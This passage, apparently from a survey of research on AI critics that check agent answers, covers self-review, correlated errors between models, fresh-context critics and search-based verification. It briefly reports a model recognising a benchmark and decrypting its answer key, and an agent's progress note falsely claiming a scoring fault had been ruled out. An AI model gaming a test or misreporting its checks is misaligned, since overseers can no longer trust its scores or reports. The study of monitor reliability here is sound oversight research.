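The earlier gains had depended on the benchmark's answer key. After each attempt, the program compared the answer with the key and asked for a review only if the answer was wrong. This gate has a catch rate of 100 percent and no false alarms, so accuracy can't fall. A request for review also reveals that the answer was wrong, so on a multiple-choice question the model can simply try another option. A deployed agent has no answer key. When Huang and colleagues removed the key, review lowered accuracy in every case in the table where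 it had previously raised it.

The wording of the request probably explains much of GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA. The model was told to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. The wrong options in this test are often loosely related to the question, so a model looking for problems can easily switch to one of them. A more neutral request, which told GPT-4-Turbo that its answer might be correct or incorrect, still lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on CommonSenseQA after one review. With samples of 200 questions, drops of this size could be due to chance, although all three wordings tested lowered accuracy.

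Zhang tested the effect of wording on a larger scale. Eleven open models answered BoolQ's yes/no questions, then revised the same first answers under each of five instructions, which ranged from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. Average accuracy fell under all five instructions, and least under the neutral one. As the requests to change the answer became more forceful, the number of right answers lost grew more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

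### Gains that come from a better prompt or a readable answer

A review can also raise accuracy by making up for a poor first prompt. In one early experiment, a model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly state that the model had to use all of them, but the review pointed out the missing ones, and the share of words used rose from 44 to 67 percent. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8 percent of the words on its first attempt, and a review lowered that to 75.1 percent.

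The grading software is another source of false gains. It looks for the answer in a fixed form, such as a letter after a marker, and scores a reply as wrong if it finds none. A model may run out of tokens before it reaches the marker, or copy a placeholder from the prompt without filling it in. If the second reply then states the same answer in readable form, the score records a correction. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these cases from real changes of answer:

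change in accuracy = real changes + right answers that became readable − right answers that became unreadable

"Real changes" here means corrections minus new errors, counted only where the software could read both replies. Chen and colleagues measured them in 29 combinations of a model and a task, using models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. In the 12 combinations where at least 5 percent of the first answers were unreadable to the software, formatting generally had a larger effect than real changes. For example, Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.5 points from reviewing its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but real changes contributed only 0.8 points.

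To check this, the researchers took the text the models had already written, added a short phrase asking for the final answer, and let the software accept only valid options. In the eight combinations with the most unreadable answers, this removed a median of 71 percent of the gap between the apparent gain and the real changes. Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 to 5.3 points. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rest came from real corrections or from the extra request itself.

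Formatting problems can also make a review look harmful. On ARC, a set of science questions, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 appeared to lose 13.7 points when the review prompt invited replies too long for the token limit, but 13.3 of those points came from unreadable answers. With better prompts, it lost 2.3 points. Similar problems may explain some of the losses from 2023 and some of the gains in later studies. In Zhang's study, Llama-3.1-8B started at only 17.4 percent on GSM8K, probably because of its first prompt, since it can solve far more of these problems when it works through them step by step.

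Some of the effect came from real changes to the answers, not just their formatting. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models made small real gains on TriviaQA, which has the same kind of short factual questions on which Gemma gained 3.7 points. The two smallest models got worse in five of six combinations, losing 2 to 5 points through real changes. Formatting gains are of little use to someone building a gate. A person reading the answer doesn't need the marker, and if another program does, an ordinary format check can find the error without a model call.

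### Results in 2026

Across the 29 open models in Zhang's study, accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 tests: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether models can tell if stated correlations support a causal claim.

Zhang trained predictors to decide from the first answer whether to request a revision. Skipping revisions saves computation, but the predictors' effect on accuracy varied widely. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8 percent with its first answers, 72.3 percent when it always revised and 86.0 percent with the predictor. On Corr2Cause, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, but using the predictor left it at 56.1 percent. Zhang then chose one policy for each model and task: never revise, always revise or follow the predictor. In 10 of the 82 cases, the chosen policy did worse than never revising.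 Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't always show that the test questions were separate from those used to build the predictor.

Two studies from late 2026 cover much stronger models. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collected 248 decisions from 26 research projects in which a senior scientist had overruled an AI agent's plan. Five models saw the project's files from just before the intervention and chose between the agent's plan and the corrected one. Each model made every choice twice, with the order of the plans reversed, which gave 2,480 choices in all. The researchers then asked the models, in the same session, to reconsider and either keep or change their answers, and later asked them again. The models could reread the files but got no feedback.

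Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, gave thirteen models a simulator with one planted flaw and had them use it to choose among four designs for software that runs language models. In half of the 58 problems, the simulator still recommended the best design, and in the other half the flaw made it recommend a wrong one. Each model attempted every problem three times, making 174 choices. A second message then asked the model to review its choice and name any limitation of the simulator that mattered.

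The percentages in brackets in this table are calculated from the published counts and accuracies.

| | Right before | Wrong choices corrected | Right choices spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, five models, first review | 39.2% | 422 of 1,509 (28%) | 302 of 971 (31%) | 44.0% |
| The same, second review | 44.0% | 264 of 1,389 (19%) | 305 of 1,091 (28%) | 42.3% |
| Hwang and colleagues, thirteen models | 58% | 179 of 955 (19%) | 50 of 1,307 (4%) | 63% |
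| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51% | 17 of 85 (20%) | 15 of 89 (17%) | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 31 of 85 (36%) | 10 of 89 (11%) | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 14 of 21 (67%) | 1 of 153 (1%) | 95% |

Accuracy rose by 4.8 points in the first row because most of the initial choices were wrong. The models changed a slightly larger share of their right choices than of their wrong ones. With only two options, changing the same number of choices at random would have raised accuracy to about 45.5 percent, which is more than the reviews achieved. GPT-5.6 Terra accounts for nearly all of the gain, with 113 of the net 120 corrections. Its accuracy rose from 29.2 to 52.0 percent, then fell to 42.7 percent after the second review.

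In one of the cases, a second review undid a correction made in the first. A small language model had scored zero on three groups of coding problems because the scoring software failed to extract the answers from its replies. The agent planned to repeat the test with a larger model, and a progress note in the files wrongly stated that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first relied on the note and chose the larger model. On the first review it questioned the note and switched to the right plan. On the second it switched back, arguing that another set of problems had passed through identical scoring code, although the files contained the code and showed that it was different.

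The files as a whole seem to have had a similar effect. All five models did better when they saw only the two plans, averaging 55.8 percent, compared with 39.2 percent when they also had the files. The files contain the earlier agent's explanations as well as the data, and the models apparently adopted some of its mistakes. A review in the agent's own conversation carries the same risk, which is one reason to try a critic in a fresh context.

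These decisions were chosen to be unusually hard. Each comes from a point where an AI agent had gone wrong, and Sun and colleagues kept almost exclusively cases where the models' answers varied. The results are a poor guide to ordinary questions, but a gate matters most on questions like these, where a language model is prone to choose the wrong answer.

The reviews in Hwang and colleagues' study went much better. Twelve of the thirteen models made more correct choices after review, and the other made one fewer. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol initially followed the simulator almost every time, and review made both more sceptical. Terra came to doubt good and bad recommendations almost equally, so it gained only two correct choices, while Sol mostly doubted bad ones. GPT-6 Astra was too sceptical at first, rejecting 20 of the 87 good recommendations. Review corrected 14 of its wrong choices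 and spoiled one right one. An agent that is right 88 percent of the time gains from review only if the share of wrong choices it corrects (cr) is more than about 7 times the share of right choices it spoils (fh). Astra's ratio was around 100, but this is a very rough figure because it rests on one spoiled choice.

Much of Sol's improvement came with evidence it had skipped at first, not from rethinking alone. It had opened the part of the simulator that contained the flaw in only 4 percent of its first turns, but in 80 percent of conversations by the end of the review. That explanation doesn't work for Astra, which had opened the relevant code in every first turn. Even so, the question about limitations showed the model where to look, which a plain request to reconsider, like the one in the research-plan study, would not have done.

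Hwang and colleagues note that they did not compare the review with an independent second attempt. In 2023, Huang and colleagues made that comparison for a related method, in which several copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions to GSM8K problems. With nine responses per problem, the debate scored 83.0 percent and a simple vote scored 88.2 percent. Without the same comparison for current models, a developer can't tell how much of Astra's gain came from reviewing its answer and how much a fresh attempt would have achieved.

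## Whether the critic makes the same mistakes as the agent

A critic can stop an error only if it does not make the same error. When it reviews the answer in the same conversation, it shares the agent's training and context. A developer can give the critic a fresh context so that the agent's reasoning does not sway it, and can hide the agent's answer until the critic has formed its own view so that the answer does not sway it either. The developer can also use a different model as the critic. Only this change can avoid mistakes that the agent learned in training, although the other model may have learned the same ones.

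### What independence means

For a gate, independence depends on how likely the critic is to err where the agent has erred. If a critic misses 20 percent of wrong answers in general and the same share of this agent's, its errors are independent of the agent's. If it misses 70 percent of this agent's wrong answers, the two share many errors, and a catch rate measured on other data is a poor guide to how many wrong answers the gate will catch.

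Suppose a critic catches 90 percent of slips, such as a miscopied digit, but no errors that come from a false assumption it shares with the agent, such as that a company directory always lists the latest revenue. A developer tests the critic on 100 wrong answers, 90 of which are slips, and it catches 81. But of every 100 wrong answers this agent gives in use, 70 come from shared assumptions and only 30 are slips, so the critic catches 27. If the agent is right 90 percent of the time and the critic rejects 5 percent of right answers, the developer would estimate from the test that 97.8 percent of passed answers are right. The true figure is 92.1 percent. The critic never catches an error like the Norvane figure, and running it again would not help.

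Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this overlap. Two models judge the same set of false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share e₁ of them, the second a share e₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

share that both accept = e₁e₂ + ρ √[e₁(1 − e₁)] √[e₂(1 − e₂)]

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. If one model accepts 10 percent of false claims, the other accepts 5 percent, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.5 percent of false claims. The weaker model would then expose 90 percent of the better model's errors by disagreeing. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5 percent, and half of the better model's errors go unnoticed. At worst, the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one does, and exposes none of its errors. Each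 model's own accuracy is the same in all three cases, so a developer can't tell how well a pair will work by testing the two models separately.

### A fresh context

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested fresh-context critics on medical images. It used six small open models that accept images, most with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The five datasets contained questions about scans and tissue samples, such as which organ an image shows or which side a finding is on. Each model answered the questions, then received the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh context and judged whether the answer was correct.

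The critics accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong answers on average, with individual models ranging from 46 to 92 percent. They also accepted a little over 80 percent of the right answers, so a critic's acceptance raised the odds that an answer was right by only about 15 percent. In 68 cases where Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted a "yes" or "no" answer, it also judged the opposite answer to the same question. It accepted the opposite answer too in 63 of those cases.

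A critic this lenient would miss many errors, whichever model made them. Jin and colleagues tested whether critics were especially lenient towards their own errors. Each of the six models judged the wrong answers of all six, without being told which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. They then used a statistical model to adjust for differences in how readily each critic accepts answers and how convincing each model's errors are.

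The result for each critic is an odds ratio, which is its odds of accepting its own errors divided by its odds of accepting other models' errors. The odds are the number of errors it accepts for each one it rejects. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the six ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. For a critic that accepts half of other models' errors, a ratio of 2.32 would mean that it accepts 70 percent of comparable errors of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 would mean 90 percent.

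Part of this is the critics' general preference for their own answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the critics favored their own right answers, but on average the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong ones. That difference was clear in three models and near zero or negative in the other three. A fresh context did not remove the preference. Jin and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, which could be shared blind spots or just a familiar style of answer.

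Direct comparisons between fresh and original sessions are scarce. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports one using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean (ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. Reviewers looked for these 150 errors in 900 sessions under ten conditions. The scores are F1 values, which fall when a reviewer misses planted errors or reports any others. Claude scored 28.6 percent in a fresh session and 27.1 percent in the original conversation, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation scored only 21.7 percent, significantly worse than the fresh session.

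*Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, had made a stronger case for fresh sessions. Song later audited the records and excluded one same-conversation run because almost all of its text appeared in the script that had written the data files, so it may not have been genuine model output. Another problem with the comparison is that the fresh reviewer saw only the work and not the original request.

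The research-plan decisions in the previous section are a better argument for a fresh context, because models chose better without the earlier agent's files. A fresh context protects against a misleading record, but these results give little reason to expect it to protect against a mistake the model would make anyway.

### Hiding the proposed answer

Seeing a plausible answer can lead a critic to agree with it. To prevent this, the program can withhold the answer, have the critic solve the problem from scratch, and compare the two results. This catches a wrong answer only if the critic reaches a different one.

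In the medical image tests, a model that tried a question again usually didn't correct its error. When Jin and colleagues had the models solve questions they had got wrong again, with the first answer hidden, 79.0 percent of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. A stricter check on 1,503 such cases found that only about 8 percent of the new answers were right. Most of these errors therefore came from the consistent way the model read the image, and random sampling played a small part. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports the same kind of error in text, where a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. Such errors stayed as common or became more common as the models grew.

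Giving the critic better access to the image did not help much either. Jin and colleagues marked the relevant region of the scan for 194 of the answers. The critics' acceptance rate then fell by 8 points for wrong answers and 6 points for right ones, so the critics became stricter but not clearly better at telling the two apart.

More specific help worked better when it could decide between the proposed answer and its alternative. The researchers used 40 scans with a marked region and asked whether the region's center was in the left or right half of the image, or in the upper or lower half. Five critics returned a correct verdict in 48 percent of attempts without help. This rose to 57 percent when they were given the coordinate that settled the question, but was 44 percent when they were given the other coordinate, which was also true but irrelevant.

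### Turning an answer into a test

Jin and colleagues built a repair called MirageCheck on this principle. It uses the same model throughout, with no extra training, and rechecks only the answers that the ordinary critic has accepted. Suppose the agent says a chest X-ray shows fluid around the left lung.

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing the agent's answer, and this time says the right lung. Another call sees both answers but not the image, and turns their disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side shows fluid at the base of the lung.
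2. **Measure.** A fresh call sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer. It writes down what it observes, and the program freezes that text.
3. **Bind.** A further call reads the frozen observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which one the agent gave, and chooses the answer that the observation supports. The program keeps the original acceptance only if that is the agent's answer.

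The rival answer determines what the model looks for but doesn't count as a vote, which matters because the rival may also be wrong. Hiding both answers from the observer during the measurement also seems to help. The share of wrong answers accepted rose by 3 points when the observer could see them.

The table compares MirageCheck with three other checks, with results averaged over all six models and five datasets. In Self-Grounded Verification, the strongest competing method, the model writes down what the image shows before it sees the proposed answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

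| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic | 73% | 16% | 1.15 |
| Solving again, answer hidden | 90% | 5% | 1.06 |
| Self-Grounded Verification | 59% | 26% | 1.26 |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 38% | 1.57 |

MirageCheck accepted far fewer wrong answers than the ordinary critic, but it rejected more than twice as many right ones. The models got about 41 percent of the questions right. At that accuracy, an answer that passed the ordinary critic would be right about 45 percent of the time, and one that passed MirageCheck about 52 percent. This is a real improvement, but 52 percent is still too low for a hospital to rely on.

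The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because the paper's averages by dataset don't match its averages by model. MirageCheck's rate of accepting wrong answers was lower than Self-Grounded Verification's by 19.4 points when averaged by dataset, as in the table, and by 14.6 points when averaged by model, as in the abstract.

MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, so the researchers also tested a majority vote of nine ordinary verdicts. When both methods gave a verdict, the vote accepted 76 percent of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 56 percent, so repeating the ordinary check doesn't explain the gain. In a loop that returned the critic's feedback to the agent for up to five rounds, the ordinary critic lowered accuracy from 41.2 to 38.6 percent. MirageCheck prevented that drop but brought almost no net improvement, with accuracy ending at 41.3 percent.

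These models are small and were tested on visual tasks. In a separate comparison, they accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on everyday ones. So the 71 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often a leading model in late 2026 would approve a wrong answer in text.

The underlying idea probably generalizes better than the numbers. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long agent tasks, similarly argues that a critic running on the same model as the agent can help when it concentrates on one claim or looks up evidence the agent missed, but that a blind spot persists if nobody examines the relevant claim. In the Norvane case, a developer could replace "Is $412 million correct?" with "Which year do the accounts behind this figure cover?" and give that question to a fresh call along with the directory page. The model could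 answer correctly even if it shared the agent's tendency to trust directories.

### A different model

If a model tends to accept its own errors, a different model seems the natural choice of critic. Tests by Lu and colleagues, whose measure of verifier gain appeared earlier, support this. On maths, logic and general knowledge, models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking other models in the same family (a series from one developer, such as Qwen3), and most from checking models in other families. Critics accepted more wrong answers from models whose written solutions more closely resembled their own.

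More capable models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their model family. This may be partly because they already check their work as they go, as Kumaran and colleagues also suggest. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the Qwen3 models' solutions but in 1 or 2 percent of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

Even different models make errors that are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have led to the same wrong option 33 percent of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure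 was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

Two accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than two inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend in 130 models. Accurate models make fewer errors, but the errors they do make are more likely to be shared. This is a problem for gates because a developer with a strong agent will usually want a strong critic too.

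Kim and colleagues also had each of several models grade the others by comparing their answers with its own. This overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

Some of these errors come from a shared way of setting up a problem. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a physics question about how many revolutions a particle makes in a synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. All four models on the panel counted the accelerating phase in the same way and answered 2,500 instead of 3,536. A critic that sets up the problem the same way as the agent will approve the wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong similarly picked the same wrong option 87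 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

### Nine critics, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much adding more critics helps to overcome shared errors. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

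The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of votes, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

With k = 9 judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, while Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02 percent of those cases.

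People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that differ from the majority's. But the result was almost the same, 1.99 effective votes, when judges chose the better of two responses on a test with clearer correct answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering lowered the number of effective votes on the sentence pairs from 2.18 to 1.94.

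The judges are now well behind the best models, but newer models also fail on the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 open-ended maths problems (5.2 percent). This is about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict, which suggests that nearly all current models fail on a few problems for a common reason. Because 17 is a small number, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

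### How much changing the family helps

Several of these studies report separate correlations for models from the same family and models from different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate unknown quantities and also compared repeated answers from one model.

| Correlation between errors | Same model | Same family | Different families |
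|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.91 | | 0.59 (any two different models) |
| Chen, 15 models, mixed questions | | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, 15 open models | | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The rows use different tasks and measures, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Replacing a model with any other model made a large difference in the one study that measured it. Choosing a model from a different family made a smaller additional difference. In each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

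A lower correlation also reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9 percent. A second way of reading the models' judgments reversed the order, with 8.4 percent for the same family and 8.9 percent for different families. In the formula for the overlap, correlation affects only the second term, which made up about half of the total, while the individual error rates affect both terms. A developer who picks a less accurate critic for the sake of variety can therefore easily end up with more shared errors.

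These correlations come from models answering the same questions or judging the same claims. A critic's task is easier in one respect, because it sees a finished answer and can look for faults in it. Lu and colleagues tested critics on other models' answers and found a clearer advantage for critics from a different model family than the answering model. Both sets of results can be true if much of the benefit comes from avoiding a model's leniency towards answers like its own.

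### One reviewer of each kind

Song's experiment compares the options using the same number of calls for each. The outside reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The 14-point gain is statistically significant, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces of work with complete records, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference of 4.1 points that is not significant. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a different reviewer from that of a more capable one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

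The two reviewers also tended to find the same errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. If their detections had been independent, both would have found only about 24 of the same errors, and together they would have found about 96 different errors instead of 85.

Song worked alone, and several choices could have affected the main result. The excluded run doesn't affect that result, since it involved only same-conversation review, but the results varied widely between repetitions. Depending on which runs are combined, the mixed pair found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors and the two Claude reviews found 30.0 to 42.7 percent. The headline figures are the highest in each range. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by line number and keyword, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Its keywords were mostly Korean, while 20 of the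 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings and exaggerated the gain from adding GPT-5.4.

A more basic limitation is that the errors were planted, and planted errors can be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes, as they were for Gemma. Claude inserted them on request in separate sessions, so a fresh Claude session had no particular reason to accept them. On an agent's real errors, a second Claude review might therefore do worse than it did here, and an outside reviewer might have a larger advantage. Testing this would require both kinds of critic to judge a large collection of a strong agent's own uncorrected errors.

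## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

Most of the critics described so far had no more evidence than the agent. A critic with a search engine can open pages that the agent never read. It also starts with an answer to test, and for some tasks, testing an answer takes less work or skill than producing one. Researchers call this the asymmetry of verification, and how much it helps depends on the task.

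### Three tasks

Sudoku is the usual example. Filling in the grid may take a long search, but to check a finished grid, a critic only has to confirm that the printed digits are unchanged and that each row, column and nine-cell box contains every digit from 1 to 9. These checks take the same time for a hard puzzle as for an easy one.

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) gives multiplying two large matrices as a task where checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices (grids of numbers) by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. A critic that recomputes the product needs another billion, and it uses the proposed answer only in the final comparison.

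That is true only if the critic recomputes everything. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a much faster test. To check whether A × B = C, the critic picks a random column x of zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx. This takes about three million multiplications, and a wrong C fails at least half the time. Twenty repetitions take about 6 percent of the original work, and a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. So having the answer does help a critic that accepts this small chance of error. In other tasks, checking an answer may look as hard as finding it only because we lack a good test.

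Checking can also be harder than solving. A programmer might write a login page in an afternoon, but showing that it has no security flaws could take a full audit or a mathematical proof. A critic that has the code can attack it and reject it if any attack succeeds, but even many failed attacks don't prove that the code is safe.

Many research answers are easier to refute than to confirm. If an agent names a scientist's earliest publication, a critic can refute the answer by finding one older paper, but confirming it would require showing that no older one exists.

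### How much work a search agent saves

Zeng and colleagues measured the asymmetry between finding and checking answers in agents that search the web. Their main test was BrowseComp, a set of about 1,200 questions whose answers are very hard to find online. One question asks for a 1992 video game and gives clues about its series, including that the first game appeared in a famous record book and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. An agent that starts from the clues has a huge number of games to consider, while a critic given a title can look up the clues one by one.

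The researchers gave each model the same search tool for finding and checking answers, and changed only the instructions. As a critic, the model had to check a proposed answer and state how confident it was that the answer met the conditions. The table shows the average number of tool calls for each task. BrowseComp-zh is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and GAIA contains more varied questions for general-purpose assistants.

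| Test | GLM-4.5, find / check | Kimi K2, find / check | Qwen3-2507, find / check |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 / 18.0 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 32.4 / 11.3 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 48.3 / 9.0 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 |
| GAIA | 17.4 / 10.6 | 6.2 / 5.8 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

GLM-4.5 needed about four times as many calls to find a BrowseComp answer as to check one, but only 1.6 times as many on GAIA. Kimi K2 needed nearly as many calls to check a GAIA answer as to find one. On xbench-DeepSearch, Zeng and colleagues judged finding and checking to be about equally hard and didn't use a critic.

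These figures measure effort, and "finding" an answer here means arriving at one, right or wrong. GLM-4.5 got only 19 percent of the BrowseComp questions right in a single such attempt. A low count for checking could also mean the model stopped looking too soon.

A model can also be good at searching but poor at checking. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for long searches, answered 43 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly, more than twice GLM-4.5's score. It was a poor critic, though, so the researchers had GLM-4.5 check its answers.

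### Choosing among several answers

To test whether checking was a good use of extra computation, Zeng and colleagues had GLM-4.5 attempt a random sample of 100 BrowseComp questions eight times each. A majority vote over the eight answers was right 35.7 percent of the time. Raising the number of attempts to 32 took about 560 more tool calls per question and raised the vote's accuracy to 40.8 percent. Having GLM-4.5 check the original eight answers took about 100 more calls per question and raised accuracy to 45 percent. The pattern was the same for Kimi K2, with lower accuracy.

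With 100 questions, the gap between 40.8 and 45 percent is about four questions, which could be due to chance. The difference in the number of calls is much larger. Shorter checks explain only part of it, since the totals work out at about 23 calls for each extra attempt and 12 or 13 for each check. The extra attempts mostly added answers that didn't help the vote. In 32 attempts, GLM-4.5 found the right answer at least once for 67 percent of the questions, so for many questions it had the answer but failed to pick it.

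Here the critic helped choose among several answers, which is easier than a gate's job of judging one. The critic scored each answer, and the vote gave more weight to answers with higher scores. For this to help, right answers only had to score higher than wrong ones to the same question. A critic that gives every right answer 95 points and every wrong answer 90 would select perfectly, but a gate that used those scores and passed anything above 80 would return every wrong answer. A gate that rejects its one answer also has nothing else to return until the agent tries again. Zeng and colleagues don't report catch or false-alarm rates, so their results don't show how well GLM-4.5 would have worked as a gate.

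A critic may also help where checking an answer is not much easier than finding it. In *Marco DeepResearch*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters that starts again from an empty context when a search goes badly. They then had the same model check each answer it proposed, using rules and web tools, and compare all the candidates at the end. This raised accuracy from 23.7 to 32.3 percent on 200 BrowseComp questions, from 61.5 to 69.9 percent on GAIA and from 72 to 82 percent on xbench-DeepSearch. The gains were about as large on the two tests where Zeng and colleagues had found little or no asymmetry between finding and checking. However, the agent could keep searching after a check, up to a limit of 600 tool calls, so some of the gain may have come from more searching.

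BrowseComp is now nearly solved. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 91.5 percent for that model, 90.8 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Teams of agents do slightly better. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists 92.2 percent for four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working in parallel and mentions 93.3 percent for a multi-agent version of Claude Mythos 5. MiroThinker-H1, a system built around verification, is on the same leaderboard with 88.2 percent in March 2026, and several single agents have since overtaken it.

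These scores may be somewhat inflated. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to the test have leaked onto the public web through papers, blog posts and code repositories, and that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized the test and decrypted its answers. Even so, a current agent makes far fewer errors for a critic to find than GLM-4.5 did. If the agent is right 91 percent of the time, a perfect critic could raise its accuracy by at most 9 points.

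### Breaking the check into small questions

DeepVerifier, the verifier that Wan and colleagues built, does judge one answer at a time. It divides the work between several model calls:

1. **Summarize the trajectory.** A model lists, step by step, which sources the agent visited and what information it took from each. It describes the run without interpreting it.
2. **Flag likely failures.** The model compares the summary with the types of failure that Wan and colleagues derived from their 555 error points. It pairs each suspicious action with one type, or reports that it found none.
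3. **Write questions.** The model proposes as few checks as possible, and at most three. Each consists of a source and a yes/no question that the source can answer.
4. **Look up the answers.** A research agent that can search the web, take screenshots and run code answers the questions in turn.
5. **Score the answer.** A judge reads the task, the proposed answer, the summary and the results of the look-ups. It writes a short explanation and then gives a score from 1 (completely incorrect) to 4 (completely correct). Scores of 1 and 2 count as a rejection.

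In the Norvane case, the summary would show that the $412 million figure came from a company directory. Relying on a secondary source is one of the listed failures, so the model might generate the question "Does Norvane's 2025 annual report give revenue of $412 million?" The research agent would open the report, find $368 million and answer no. The judge would then have good reason to reject the answer, even if the summary had left out the footnote with the year.

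For this answer, the critic has to open the same document the agent should have opened, so checking takes almost as much work as a good search would have. But the critic has a definite claim to test and a reason to distrust its source. The agent had no such reason when it accepted the directory's figure.

Wan and colleagues tested the method on answers that a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent had given to GAIA questions that require web browsing. They compared it with two simpler critics that used the same model. One couldn't look anything up. The other could use the web but didn't break the check into questions, and it tended to solve the whole task again. The counts in this table are derived from the published percentages, which correspond to 42 wrong answers and 48 right ones. Precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong.

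| Critic | Wrong answers caught, of 42 | Right answers rejected, of 48 | Precision | Pass reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No look-up | 6 (14.29%) | 0 | 100% | 57% |
| Solves the task again | 20 (47.62%) | 3 | 86.96% | 67% |
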